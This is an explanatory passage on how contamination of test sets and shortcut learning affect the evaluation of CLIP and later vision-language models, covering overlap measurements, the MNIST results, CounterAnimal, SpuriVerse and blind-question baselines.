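A zero-shot score can be a valid estimate of a model's error. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model need not have been trained for the task it is tested on. But the model must be independent of the test pictures, which is hard to guarantee if it was trained on much of the web. Many test sets consist of web photographs, so a crawl can collect the originals, copies on other sites, or the published test set itself.

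Radford and colleagues measured this overlap after training. They ran a program that detects near-duplicates on each of 35 test collections, checked its matches by eye, and chose a similarity threshold for each collection. This divided the test pictures into an overlapping part and a clean part. If o is the overlapping share, the copies change the reported accuracy by

A(all) − A(clean) = o · ( A(overlap) − A(clean) )

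CLIP's developers found no overlap between its training data and nine of the test collections, and the median overlap across all the collections was 2.2%. The largest resulting increase in accuracy was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap, so CLIP did about five points better on the copies than on the other pictures. In a set that tests guessing the country where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the pictures overlapped, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The captions of these copies often did not mention the place, so memorising them would not have supplied the answer.

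These figures are reassuring about copies, but nobody could check how many the program had missed among 400 million pictures, and the supposed copies may have been harder or easier than the other test images. In one video collection, CLIP scored about 20 points lower on the supposed copies, many of which were black frames between scenes. CLIP's developers also repeatedly checked its scores on full validation sets while designing it, so the model was not entirely independent of the tests even where no copies existed.

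A test set can still resemble the training data after copies are removed. A web collection contains many sketches and artworks, so a test on sketches is a new domain for an ImageNet classifier but perhaps not for CLIP. The handwritten digits in MNIST gave a clearer test, because Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training images and found almost none that resembled them. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem and instead relies on its training data containing something similar to almost any image, an assumption they call naive.

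When a company does not publish its training data, outsiders cannot search it for copies of test images. They can instead test the model on photographs taken after the data was collected, or on ones that have never been online. Two of the nine test collections that had no overlap with CLIP's training data had none because their material was newer. But once researchers publish such photographs, later models may train on them. New photographs also protect only against memorising, since a shortcut such as the snow behind polar bears can work on them too.

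### Models that answer questions about pictures

Newer vision-language models write answers to questions about a picture, often by connecting an image network like CLIP's to a large language model. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible labels for each photograph. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy group to 39.7% on the hard one, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. Wang and colleagues note that these drops are smaller than those of many CLIP models. Relative to accuracy on the easy group, however, MiniGPT-4 lost 17% and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%, compared with 18% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Both models are far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

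*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a way to find shortcuts in such models without guessing them in advance. The researchers collected questions about real pictures that a strong model had answered wrongly. People, working with a model, picked out the mistakes that seemed to come from a misleading cue. The researchers then used a generative program to produce pictures with and without each cue, and tested several models on both. A large fall in accuracy when the cue is present confirms that a model relies on it. Because the search starts from one model's failures, the results can show that a shortcut exists but not how often it causes mistakes in ordinary use.

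Models that answer questions about pictures can use another shortcut, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. Testers can check for this by removing the picture. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly with the picture and 45% without it. Guessing would give 25%, so the model could score 20 points above chance from the wording, general knowledge or memory of the test. Like Shamir's use of background patches, this check shows how well a model can do without the intended signal. It cannot detect a shortcut inside the picture, because removing the picture removes both the object and the background.

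Broad training can also replace old weaknesses with new ones. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP's internal features for those that contributed more than expected to confident answers, and found over 220 cases of failure. Some were familiar visual shortcuts. Others came from the link between images and language, such as writing inside the picture or ambiguous words like "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP resisted the visual shortcuts better than linear classifiers did, but handled writing and ambiguous words much worse. A test limited to the shortcuts known from ImageNet would have shown the improvement and missed the new weaknesses.

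Work from August 2026 suggests that the correlations within a web collection matter as well as its breadth. Stojnić and colleagues used CLIP's method to train networks on three sets of 6.4 million web pictures that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the subject. The networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation were the most easily misled by traces of the camera and the worst at recognising objects.
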